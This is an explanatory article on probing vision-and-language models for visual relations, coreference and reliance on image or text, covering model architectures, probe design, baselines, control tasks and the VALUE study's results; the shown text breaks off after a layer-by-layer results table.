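# Probing vision-and-language models for visual relations, coreference and reliance on image or text

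## Image-text models and the questions put to them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a photograph, while others, including widely used chat assistants, answer questions about a picture in free text. Developers usually report a model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers who probe a model instead study what information about the picture and the sentence it holds internally, and whether its output depends on that information. They usually keep the trained model's parameters fixed, record the numbers it computes for a given picture and sentence, and test whether they can determine a particular fact from those numbers, such as whether one object lies on top of another.

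### From a picture and a caption to tokens

Almost every VLM is built around a transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence of vectors, each a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The items in the sequence are called tokens. For a transformer to process a photograph of a man wearing a hat with the caption "a man wearing a hat", both the photograph and the caption must first be converted into tokens.

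Text is simple to encode. A tokenizer splits the caption into words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each of these tokens. The caption here becomes five tokens, one per word. Since a transformer on its own ignores order, the model also adds a vector that marks each token's position. Without the position vectors, "man wearing hat" and "hat wearing man" would be the same input.

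VLMs commonly process the picture in one of two ways. Those of 2019 and 2020 mostly relied on an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around likely objects. In Microsoft's UNITER (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), each box becomes one token. One learned layer converts the detector's features for the box, another converts seven numbers (the box's four edges, width, height and area), and the model adds the two results. The man and the hat each get a token, as perhaps do the man's jacket and the wall behind him.

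Most models since then cut the picture into a grid of small squares, say 16 by 16 pixels, and make a token from each. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, explains that boxes give a short list of discrete objects but may miss the scene as a whole, while patches cover the whole picture. With boxes, a researcher running a probe can use a single token for "the hat". With patches, the hat spreads over a dozen tokens, some of which also contain a bit of wall, so the researcher has to decide which ones count and usually averages them.

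### Layers, hidden states and attention

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "hat" reflects only the word and its position. Higher up, it also reflects other words in the text, such as "man" and "wearing", and, if the sequence includes image tokens, the boxes or patches of the photograph.

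Attention does the mixing. For token i, the layer computes a score s against every token j and turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)), with s(i, j) = (Q hᵢ) · (K hⱼ) / √d

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are hidden states from the layer below, Q and K are matrices learned in training, and d is the length of the vectors Q hᵢ and K hⱼ. Token i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ α(i, j) V hⱼ, where V is a third learned matrix. The layer adds this sum to hᵢ and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the full equations. Each layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own Q, K and V.

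The base version of UNITER has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. If the detector returns 36 boxes for our photograph, the sequence has 43 tokens: 36 boxes, five words and two special markers. Each head computes 43 × 43 weights, so the 144 heads produce 266,256 weights for this one picture and caption. The hidden states across the 12 layers add nearly 400,000 numbers. With this many values to search, a probing experiment could easily find a pattern by chance.

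To judge whether a caption fits a picture, a model needs a single vector for the whole input. BERT, Google's 2018 text model and the template for UNITER, gets this vector from one of the two special markers, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which it places at the front of the sequence. The token corresponds to no word, so any information about the input in its final hidden state has to come from the other tokens. Chen and colleagues trained UNITER to turn that hidden state into a matching score between 0 and 1, using true pairs and pairs in which they had swapped in a random picture or caption. A random swap is usually obvious from the objects alone, so the model rarely needs to encode that the man is wearing the hat and not holding it. This is one reason to ask whether it encodes the relation at all.

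### How the models join image and text

UNITER is a single-stream model, in which one transformer processes all 43 tokens as one sequence and any token can attend to any other from the first layer. Tan and Bansal's *LXMERT* (2019) describes a two-stream model, which processes the caption alone through nine layers and the detected objects alone through five, then joins them in five cross-modal layers. In each cross-modal layer, words first attend to objects and objects to words (cross-attention), and then words attend to words and objects to objects. Researchers can learn from how UNITER's CLS token divides its attention between picture and caption, but not from how LXMERT's does, because LXMERT's architecture fixes that division in advance.

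Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, use one encoder to turn the image into a vector and another to turn the caption into a vector, then score the pair by the similarity of the two. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Because words never attend to image patches, there is no cross-modal attention to inspect, and anything the caption conveys about who wears what has to fit into one vector. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports layer-by-layer probes of CLIP's text encoder at the token that closes the caption, where this vector is formed.

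UNITER and LXMERT are outdated, since neither can hold a conversation and the field has largely dropped the object detectors they use. Current probing work concentrates on generative VLMs, which are language models that receive image tokens along with the prompt and generate an answer one token at a time. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) describes the structure these models share. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts them to the format of word vectors, and the language model processes them before the text. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the encoder comes from CLIP and the adapter is a single learned matrix W. If Z is the encoder's output for our photograph, the visual tokens are H = W Z, each as long as a word vector.

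Some later models take in images differently. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token and also adds features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. The image therefore enters at four points, and a probe on the input tokens alone misses part of what the model receives. Other designs have no image encoder. Gemma 4 12B Unified turns each square of 48 by 48 pixels into one token using little more than linear layers and normalisation. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts this input pipeline, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces encoder-free designs back to Fuyu, a 2023 model.

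Generative VLMs also have no CLS token. The last input token takes over its role, because the model computes the first word of the answer from that token's hidden state. Each token typically draws only on tokens before it, so in a model that places the picture ahead of the question, the hidden states of the hat's patches cannot depend on the question. The readout position, meaning the layer and token from which a probe takes its input, therefore affects what the probe can find. In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) read four positions in each of 18 open-source VLMs: the object's image vectors as they enter the language model, the same object's image tokens at a later layer, the object's name in the question, and the last input token.

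### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Suppose a benchmark pairs our photograph with the question "What is the man wearing on his head?" The right answer is "a hat", and a language model would guess the same without the photograph. Parcalabescu and Frank note that if "two" is the most frequent answer to questions that begin "How many", a model can do well on them without using the image.

Tan and Bansal's results for LXMERT show that a model can answer many questions about images from the text alone, though this varies by test. On VQA, a standard set of questions about photographs, a baseline with access only to the text answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT. On GQA, another such set, the figures were 41.1% and 60.3%. On NLVR2, where the model has to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, the text-only baseline got 51.1%, close to chance, and LXMERT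 got 76.2%.

Stronger language models have made the problem worse, since they can answer more questions from general knowledge. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. The models still got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests university-level subjects. Some of that is lucky guessing among the listed options. Even so, Yuan and colleagues removed 9,465 of the 23,250 items because the models answered them correctly too often without the image (above 80% for yes/no items, above 50% for the rest). In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading commercial models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no image. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark,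 and it beat both the large models and human radiologists on held-out questions.

Test makers can write questions that are hard to answer without the image. The six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) scored 1–9% on its questions when the image was missing. A high text-only score means that the questions cannot show whether a model uses the image when it has one. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy ranged from 49% to 60% without the image and from 57% to 94% with it, so a model that scores 57% with the image is hard to distinguish from one that guesses.

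Even when a question can't be answered without the photograph, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model encodes visual relations. A model could answer "a hat" because it encodes a man, a hat and the relation between them, or because it encodes a hat somewhere in the photograph and guesses the rest from what is likely.

### VALUE, the first systematic study

In 2020, very little work had examined what image-text models encode, beyond some pictures of attention maps. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of tests for this called VALUE (Vision-And-Language Understanding Evaluation). It tested one model of each leading design: UNITER-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and LXMERT, which has nine text layers, five image layers and five cross-modal layers. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on UNITER.

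Cao and colleagues took their examples from two datasets. In Flickr30k Entities, each caption describes a whole photograph, and annotators have linked its noun phrases to boxes in the picture; for our caption they would link "a hat" to the box around the hat. Visual Genome has several short captions per picture, each about one region, and a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, such as man–wearing–hat. Flickr30k Entities has only five or six annotated boxes per picture and Visual Genome two to four, whereas these models typically receive 36. The researchers therefore ran a Faster R-CNN detector on every picture and combined its boxes with the annotated ones. The detector and both VLMs had already been trained on Visual Genome. For Flickr30k, the UNITER team had taken some care to keep overlapping photographs out of training.

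Cao and colleagues asked five questions. The first was whether image and text fuse more in higher layers. To test this, they used an algorithm to sort each layer's hidden states into two clusters and measured how closely the clusters matched the division into words and boxes; a weaker match indicates more fusion. The second was whether image or text matters more for the model's prediction, which they tested by adding up the attention that UNITER's CLS token gives to each. The third was whether the model links a phrase, such as "a hat", to the box it refers to, a relation called visual coreference. The fourth was whether the model captures relations within the picture, for example whether the hidden states of a man's box and a hat's box encode that he is wearing it. The fifth was how much linguistic information the models encode compared with BERT, tested on nine tasks such as recovering a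 sentence's length or the tense of its verb.

### Four kinds of evidence

VALUE used attention weights and small trained classifiers as evidence. Later work also tests the model's answers and runs experiments that alter its input or internals.

Attention weights are the easiest to collect, because the model computes them anyway. A researcher can check whether some head gives the word "hat" a large weight on the hat's box and a small one on a randomly chosen box. The weights show which tokens a layer mixed and in what proportions, and so where information could have passed. But each weight only scales the vector V hⱼ, which may carry nothing about hats, so the weights cannot establish what information passed. The number of tokens also distorts comparisons between image and text. With 36 boxes and five words, a head that spread its weight evenly would put 88% on the image, regardless of the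 image's importance.

A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's hidden state h (or a set of attention weights). Only the classifier is trained, while the model stays frozen. The linear probe that Yang and colleagues used computes W h + b, one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. For example, one could train a probe on hidden states from photographs of men wearing hats and men holding them, then test it on new photographs. If the probe succeeds and beats suitable controls, the information is present in h and a simple classifier can extract it, but the model may not use it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), on hazard detection at construction sites, and *CueClash* (2026), on depth in pictures, both include this caveat about their own probes. *CueClash* also notes that the open model it probed is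 far weaker than the best commercial systems, whose internals outside researchers cannot inspect.

Behavioural tests need no access to the model's internals. The experimenter writes a foil, a caption made false by one small change, and checks whether the model's output distinguishes it from the true caption. For our photograph the foil could be "a man holding a hat". Parcalabescu and Frank distinguish two ways of scoring. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model prefers the true caption when it can compare both. Alignment accuracy is how often it correctly judges whether a single caption fits, which is harder because it has no second caption to compare. Since everything else stays constant, a consistent preference is good evidence that the changed detail affects the output. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not encode the relation, or may encode it and not use it. A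 badly chosen foil, such as "a hat wearing a man", can also be recognised from its wording alone.

Only ablation and intervention directly test what a model uses. In an ablation, the researcher blanks the image or the text, or removes part of the model, and measures how the output changes. Parcalabescu and Frank object to measuring this by accuracy alone, because a model can use both image and text and still answer wrongly. In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's internal activations during a run. Yang and colleagues, for example, shift a hidden state towards the average for a different answer, check whether the model's answer changes to match, and compare the effect with that of a random shift of the same size. Models like Qwen3-VL take in a picture at several points. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object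 in a photograph, fed the altered version to some entry points and the original to the others, and asked for the object's colour. In DeepStack, the model whose design Qwen3-VL adapted, 63% of answers changed when only the later entry points received the new colour, and 5% when only the first did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the first entry point changed 65–74% of answers, and recolouring at the later ones changed none. An ordinary benchmark could not have revealed this difference, because it feeds the same picture to every entry point. However, an intervention can push the model into a state that no real photograph would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

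## Training a probe and choosing its baselines

Suppose a probe on UNITER's hidden states distinguishes men wearing hats from men holding them in 80% of new photographs. The hidden states may encode the relation, but the probe could also reach 80% because most hats in the dataset are on heads, because the caption reveals the answer, or because the detector's features for a worn hat already differ from those for a held one. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to set up the probe carefully and compare its score with several baselines.

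### Labels and readout position

The researcher defines the property, then finds labels for it, usually in an existing dataset. In *Localization vs. Semantics*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested how well five image models encode object names, using 1.3 million boxes from Visual Genome with 151 different names. They also tested attributes such as colour and material, which annotators had marked as present, absent or unknown. Li and colleagues counted "unknown" as absent but gave it a weight of only 0.001 in training, and they gave rare attributes more weight than common ones. Cao and colleagues balanced their relation labels by sampling at most 15,000 pairs of any one type from about 1.5 million relations in Visual Genome, and at most five of the same type from one annotation. Such choices affect the score, so the results of two probes for the same property may not be comparable.

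The next choice is the readout position. For an object in a patch-based model, Li and colleagues averaged the features inside the object's box. Generative VLMs have many more possible positions, and the choice can decide the result. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that generate extra vectors, meant to hold visual detail, before answering a multiple-choice question. In the baseline version, a linear probe for the correct answer reached 69.1% at the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, but 32.5% at the extra vector that the model feeds back into itself. In a version trained with added noise, the figures were 66.0% and 41.9%.

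A bad readout position can also leak the label. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, probes for signs that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. He reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the answer, because a state computed over the answer also reflects the probability the model assigns to that answer. In a single-stream VLM, the image box around a man can attend to the caption, so if the caption reads "a man wearing a hat", a probe on the box may only be recovering a word from that text. Cao and colleagues note a similar leak in their coreference test, where a phrase like "a guard with a white hat" can reveal the label without the picture.

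The researcher also has to choose a layer. Trying all 12 and reporting the best test score favours whichever layer scored well by chance, so the researcher should choose the layer using separate validation data.

### The linear probe

The standard classifier is linear, like the one Yang and colleagues used. To train it, the researcher turns its scores for the K classes into probabilities, so that class c gets

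p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where each class has its own weight vector w and a constant b. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the cross-entropy, −Σₙ log p(yₙ | hₙ), which is large when the probe gives the true label yₙ a low probability. With hidden states of 768 numbers and 32 relation types, the probe has 24,608 parameters.

A relation involves two boxes, such as one around a man and one around a hat. If the researcher joins their hidden states end to end, a linear probe adds a score for the man to a score for the hat, and cannot respond to how the two combine. Cao and colleagues instead used w · (A hᵢ ⊙ B hⱼ), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and A and B are learned matrices of 768 by 768. This probe multiplies the two hidden states together and has about 1.2 million parameters, though they call it a linear classifier.

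A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a hidden layer between h and the class scores, which it computes as W₂ g(W₁ h), where g sets negative numbers to zero. It can find patterns that no linear probe can, but it can also learn more of the task on its own. Li and colleagues kept their classifiers as simple as possible for this reason.

### Splitting the data

A probe should be tested on different examples from those it was trained on, but in image datasets a random split of the examples is not enough. If man–wearing–hat is in the training set and man–holding–cup, from the same photograph, is in the test set, the probe has already trained on that man's hidden state. The researcher should therefore keep all examples from the same photograph on one side of the split, and do the same for photographs of the same scene.

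A study of 3D reasoning from October 2026 used objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and gave the model two views of each. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been used for testing. They kept all the data from each object in the same fifth.

The examples with different labels also need to come from the same kind of source. Braun points out that a probe will use anything that separates two sets. Earlier work tried to distinguish documents a language model had trained on from those it had not, but the two sets came from different dates, and a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart by topic and style. Braun requires that someone who reads only the items be unable to guess which set they belong to. If the photographs of worn hats came from fashion catalogues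 and those of held hats from street scenes, a probe could score well by detecting the catalogues' studio backgrounds.

### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What the researcher does | Rival explanation for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Computes the score of random guessing | There are few classes |
| Majority class | Always predicts the most common label | One label dominates the data |
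| Shuffled labels | Retrains the probe on the same inputs with the labels in random order | Luck, especially with little data |
| Untrained copy | Trains the probe on the same architecture with random weights | The input and the architecture suffice without any training of the model |
| Bag of words | Trains a probe that gets only the list of words | The wording gives away the label |
| Raw detector features | Trains the probe on box features that have not yet entered the VLM | The detector had already encoded the property |
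| Unrelated caption | Runs the model on the image with another image's caption | The information came from the text |

Chance accuracy and majority-class accuracy can differ a lot. One yes/no question in the 3D study is whether an object has a column above a certain height. Random guessing gets 50%, but always giving the more common answer gets 77%, so a probe with 75% accuracy would do worse than the majority-class baseline.

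Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how high it can score by chance. The 3D study retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels and compared the real score with the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. For yes/no questions it measured AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. With only 100 objects, the 95th percentile was usually 0.58 to 0.60. On features from the image encoder SigLIP 2, a probe for the tall column scored 0.99, well above that range. A probe for whether the object's silhouette is symmetric scored 0.56, which is above 0.5 but below the 0.58 that shuffled labels exceeded 5% of the time. Scores just above the threshold also call for caution, because the study reports 60 such comparisons for six encoders and did not correct for their number. About three would pass by chance even if no encoder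 held any of the information.

Retraining the probe matters because resampling only the test items ignores the chance variation from training. In Braun's simulations, this shortcut produced false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that refitted the probe on permuted labels.

An untrained copy often does well, because random weights still pass on much of the input. In text, the vector for "hat" remains different from the vector for "cup" after a random network has mixed in some neighbouring words, and a probe can use that difference. In vision-and-language models, Cao and colleagues' probe for the type of thing a phrase refers to got 58% or 66% from the attention weights of untrained models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A probe's lead over the untrained copy is therefore a better estimate of what training contributed than its lead over chance.

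The last three baselines in the table depend on the kind of input. The bag-of-words baseline matters most for spatial words, since a caption may state the relation. Cao and colleagues used raw detector features and unrelated captions in their tests of relations between boxes. If a probe does no better on UNITER's hidden states than on the detector's features, UNITER has not made the relation easier to read. If the score falls when the caption is unrelated, part of the information came from the caption, even though the probe reads only image tokens.

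### Control tasks and selectivity

Part of a probe's score may come from memorising which label goes with which word or object, and shuffled labels do not show how much. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline that does. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Hat" might be an adverb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, but a probe with enough parameters can memorise them and apply them to the test set. Fully shuffled labels would give each occurrence of "hat" its own random tag, so memorising them would not help on the test set. *Understanding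 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks only as random labels on the inputs, which leaves out this difference.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. For example, a researcher might have 10,000 person-object pairs, half labeled "wearing" and half "holding". To make the control labels, she tosses a coin once for each object name, so every hat could be labeled "holding" and every bag "wearing".

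| Probe (invented figures) | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 62% | 22 points |
| MLP | 87% | 83% | 4 points |

The MLP is more accurate, but it learns an arbitrary list of names almost as well as it learns the relation, so its 87% accuracy is weak evidence of what the model encodes. Even a probe that memorises perfectly can only guess on object names that never occurred in training, so if 10% of the test pairs involve such a name, the best possible control score is 95%.

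In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

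Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. By accuracy, the second layer is hardly better than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. They suggest that probes on the second layer depend less on identifying the word and more on something the model learned.

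The right control depends on what a probe could learn instead of the property being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early steps, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state is. One control therefore assigns each step a random label shared by all its states, and another shuffles the real labels within each step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. An equivalent control for a VLM would shuffle labels among pairs with the same object names, or among boxes in the same part of the picture.

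Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a learned prompt in place of a separate classifier. On a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, the method scored 74.5%, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The reason may be that control tasks attribute success on random labels to the probe alone, even though those labels depend on the word's identity, which the model encodes.

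### Information in the input and information within reach

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy on test data is, on average, at least as high. Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the strongest probe available, and Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes the property and a probe that has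 learned it makes no sense, because the two are the same.

The argument is also an objection to probing itself. A perfect probe would find exactly as much about a property in a model's hidden states as in the raw text, so its score would describe the language and not the model. Processing can only lose information, so the hidden states cannot contain more about the property than the input does. Because hidden states are continuous numbers, different sentences almost certainly produce different ones. If they do, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states and compute the property from it, so the hidden states contain no less than the input either. The same holds for images. If the pixels determine whether a man is wearing a hat, and the network loses nothing relevant to that, a strong enough probe will find the relation in any layer, trained or not.

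Pimentel and colleagues kept baselines but preferred to compare a representation with a simplified version of itself. For English parts of speech, the entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's hidden states left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on fastText vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, left 0.39. Context therefore added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages on this task. In several others the estimated gain was negative, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limits of training on finite data, so real probes evidently fall short of the perfect ones assumed in the argument. Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may measure something else useful, which they call ease of extraction, and urge researchers to define it properly.

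A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed one such measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending 1,000 yes/no labels without using the hidden states costs 1,000 bits. If the hidden states predict the labels, Alice can send fewer, but Bob also needs the probe that makes the predictions, and a complicated probe costs bits too. In the easier of their two methods, Alice first sends a small block of labels in full. Both sides train a probe on it, Alice uses that probe to compress the next, larger block, and they repeat until the data run out. If t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of classes, the total is

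L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1 | hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on everything sent so far. The total is small when a probe can learn the property from few examples. The other method charges directly for the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher on the random control labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length gave the expected order, with 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the control. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings on this layer, and description length in none. Trained layers also needed fewer bits than randomly initialised ones in nearly all their comparisons. The exception was coreference between phrases in a text, where the two methods disagreed about ELMo's second layer.

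Measuring description length answers much of Pimentel and colleagues' objection. In theory, all layers may contain the same information yet differ greatly in how much data and how large a probe it takes to extract it, and the rest of the network is also limited in what it can extract. But description length doesn't measure whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

### When a probe fails

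A model may still encode a property even if a probe for it performs no better than its baselines. Braun, summarising earlier work, notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen position. Hewitt and Liang found that an MLP was more accurate than a probe limited to a simple product of two hidden states (92.3% against 89.0%) at identifying which word another word grammatically depends on. The gap remained for the best probes they could design for selectivity, so simple probes miss some of this information.

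The 3D study shows that a weak probe can make an encoder seem to lose information it preserves. The study tested whether image encoders preserve the exact number of blocks of each colour. The researchers first averaged each encoder's features over the picture and trained linear probes on about 80 objects at a time. These probes got every count right for at most 3.5% of objects on any encoder. The researchers then used up to 800 new objects to train an attention-based probe, which can weight individual patches. On the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B, it got every count right for 14.7% of test objects after training on 200 objects, 42.0% after 400 and 61.7% after 800, and accuracy was still rising. The extra data explains only part of this gain, because a linear probe on averaged features reached only 21.0%. The best probe also depended on the encoder. A probe that adds up counts patch by patch did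 better than the attention-based one on Qwen's features (77.0%) but worse on those of Gemma 4 31B (37.3% against 44.7%).

A researcher reporting a negative result should show that the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, can find another property of similar difficulty, and that the probe's score has stopped improving as the training set grows. Comparing several readout positions also helps. Even then, the result applies only to those probes at those positions.

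### VALUE's fusion test

Baselines matter just as much when there is no trained classifier, as in VALUE's fusion test. To sort each layer's hidden states, Cao and colleagues used k-means clustering, which here divides the vectors from one picture and caption into two groups so that each lies close to the centre of its group. They scored the match with the true division into boxes and words by normalized mutual information (NMI) and averaged the result over all examples. NMI is 1 when the clusters match the true division exactly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Its usual form is

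NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / ½[H(U) + H(V)]

where U is the clustering and V the true division. Scores in between are hard to read intuitively. Take an invented case with 36 boxes and five words. If one cluster holds all five words plus ten boxes, and the other holds the remaining 26 boxes, NMI is only 0.27, although the words have stayed together.

| Layer (Flickr30k Entities) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last | Untrained copy |
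|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.99 at every layer |
| LXMERT, cross-modal layers | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 at every layer |

(LXMERT's fifth cross-modal layer is also its last.)

Cao and colleagues conclude from the trained scores that image and text fuse more and more with depth in UNITER, while in LXMERT they move apart until the last layer. But the UNITER score stays between 0.36 and 0.41 for the first eight layers and drops only in the last four, so the decline is less gradual than their conclusion suggests.

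With random weights, UNITER keeps boxes and words almost perfectly apart at every layer. Training lowers the first-layer score from 0.99 to 0.36, and in the trained model the score falls only to 0.20 over the remaining eleven layers. Most of what the test detects therefore happens at or before the first layer. It may come from the learned layers that convert words and boxes into vectors of similar size and direction, rather than from attention passing information between them.

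For LXMERT the baseline is 0.56, because its cross-attention mixes the two inputs even with random weights. The gap between this and UNITER's baseline of 0.99 is due to architecture alone, so comparing the two models' trained scores directly doesn't show which is better at fusing image and text. Compared with its own baseline, LXMERT mixes the inputs more in its first two cross-modal layers and its last, and less in its third and fourth. On Visual Genome, though, the last layer scores 0.57, about the same as the untrained model. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT separates image and text because it uses different parameters for each. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained copy also has separate parameters and scores 0.56. Training also pushes the two apart in the middle layers.

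Neither reading shows that information has passed between image and text. K-means picks the division that makes the tightest groups, which in a trained model may separate people from background, or a few outlying tokens from the rest. A linear probe might still tell every box from every word in the same hidden states. Two sets of vectors can also lie close together without either containing information about the other.

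## Probing hidden states for relations between objects

A trained probe can test for more specific information than clustering can, such as whether the hidden states of two boxes, one around a man and one around a hat, encode that he is wearing it. Cao and colleagues ran such tests as part of VALUE. Their scores look impressive, but much of the gain may come from the captions.

### VALUE's two relation tasks

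Both tasks start from a pair of boxes in a Visual Genome image. In relation identification, the probe predicts whether the annotators recorded any relation between the two objects, so chance accuracy is 50%. In relation classification, it predicts which relation they recorded, such as "on", "wearing", "eating" or "covering". Cao and colleagues put chance at 3.33%, which corresponds to 30 types of relation, although they also say there are 32. They assumed that each relation could be determined from the two objects, without the rest of the image or the text.

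They first looked for single attention heads that connect related boxes. In UNITER, the best head for "wearing" gave related boxes an average weight of 0.311, while the best head for random pairs gave 0.049. For "on", the figures were 0.154 and 0.055. One head in the tenth layer had the highest weight for four of the seven relations they list. However, these heads could be responding to overlap between boxes rather than to the relations. The box around a hat usually lies inside the box around its wearer, while two random boxes often don't overlap, so a head that gives more weight to overlapping boxes would show the same gap.

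Cao and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the weights of all 144 heads. For boxes i and j it computes

Σₖ (wₖ αₖ(i, j) + uₖ αₖ(j, i))

where αₖ is the attention weight in head k, and wₖ and uₖ are learned. (The printed formula has αₖ(i, j) in both terms, probably a misprint.) On relation classification the probe got 24.67% for UNITER and 18.89% for LXMERT, against 11.4% and 9.34% for untrained copies. An unrelated caption barely changed the scores, which were 23.64% and 18.42%, so this result does not come from the text.

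On relation identification in VALUE, the attention probe scored 69.81% for UNITER and 67.53% for LXMERT, and about 65% for both when the caption was unrelated to the image. This is the best evidence in VALUE that the models get some information about relations from the image, but it is weak because Cao and colleagues have no baseline that uses only the names of the two objects. Knowing that the boxes contain a man and a hat already makes "wearing" a good guess.

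### The layer-by-layer results

The hidden-state probe did much better. For each layer, Cao and colleagues trained the probe described earlier, which multiplies two hidden states, on the hidden states of the two boxes. It takes no word tokens as input. The table gives its accuracy on relation classification, in per cent. LXMERT's layers 1 to 5 process only the image, and layers 6 to 10 are cross-modal.

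| Probe input | UNITER, right caption | UNITER, unrelated caption | LXMERT, right caption | LXMERT, unrelated caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detector features | 36.38 | 36.38 | 36.38 | 36.38 |
| Layer 1 | 37.70 | 37.31 | 36.61 | 36.57 |
| Layer 5 | 47.67 | 37.49 | 36.45 | 36.43 |
| Layer 6 | 46.46 | 37.54 | 67.82 | 13.20 |
| Layer 8 | 45.32 | 37.71 | 68.67 | 11.93 |
| Layer 9 | 54.35 | 37.71 | 68.57 | 12.11 |
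| Layer 10 | 55.66 | 37.06 | 69.66 | 12.07 |
| Layer 11 | 56.64 | 36.72 | – | – |
| Layer 12 | 55.22 | 36.65 | – | – |

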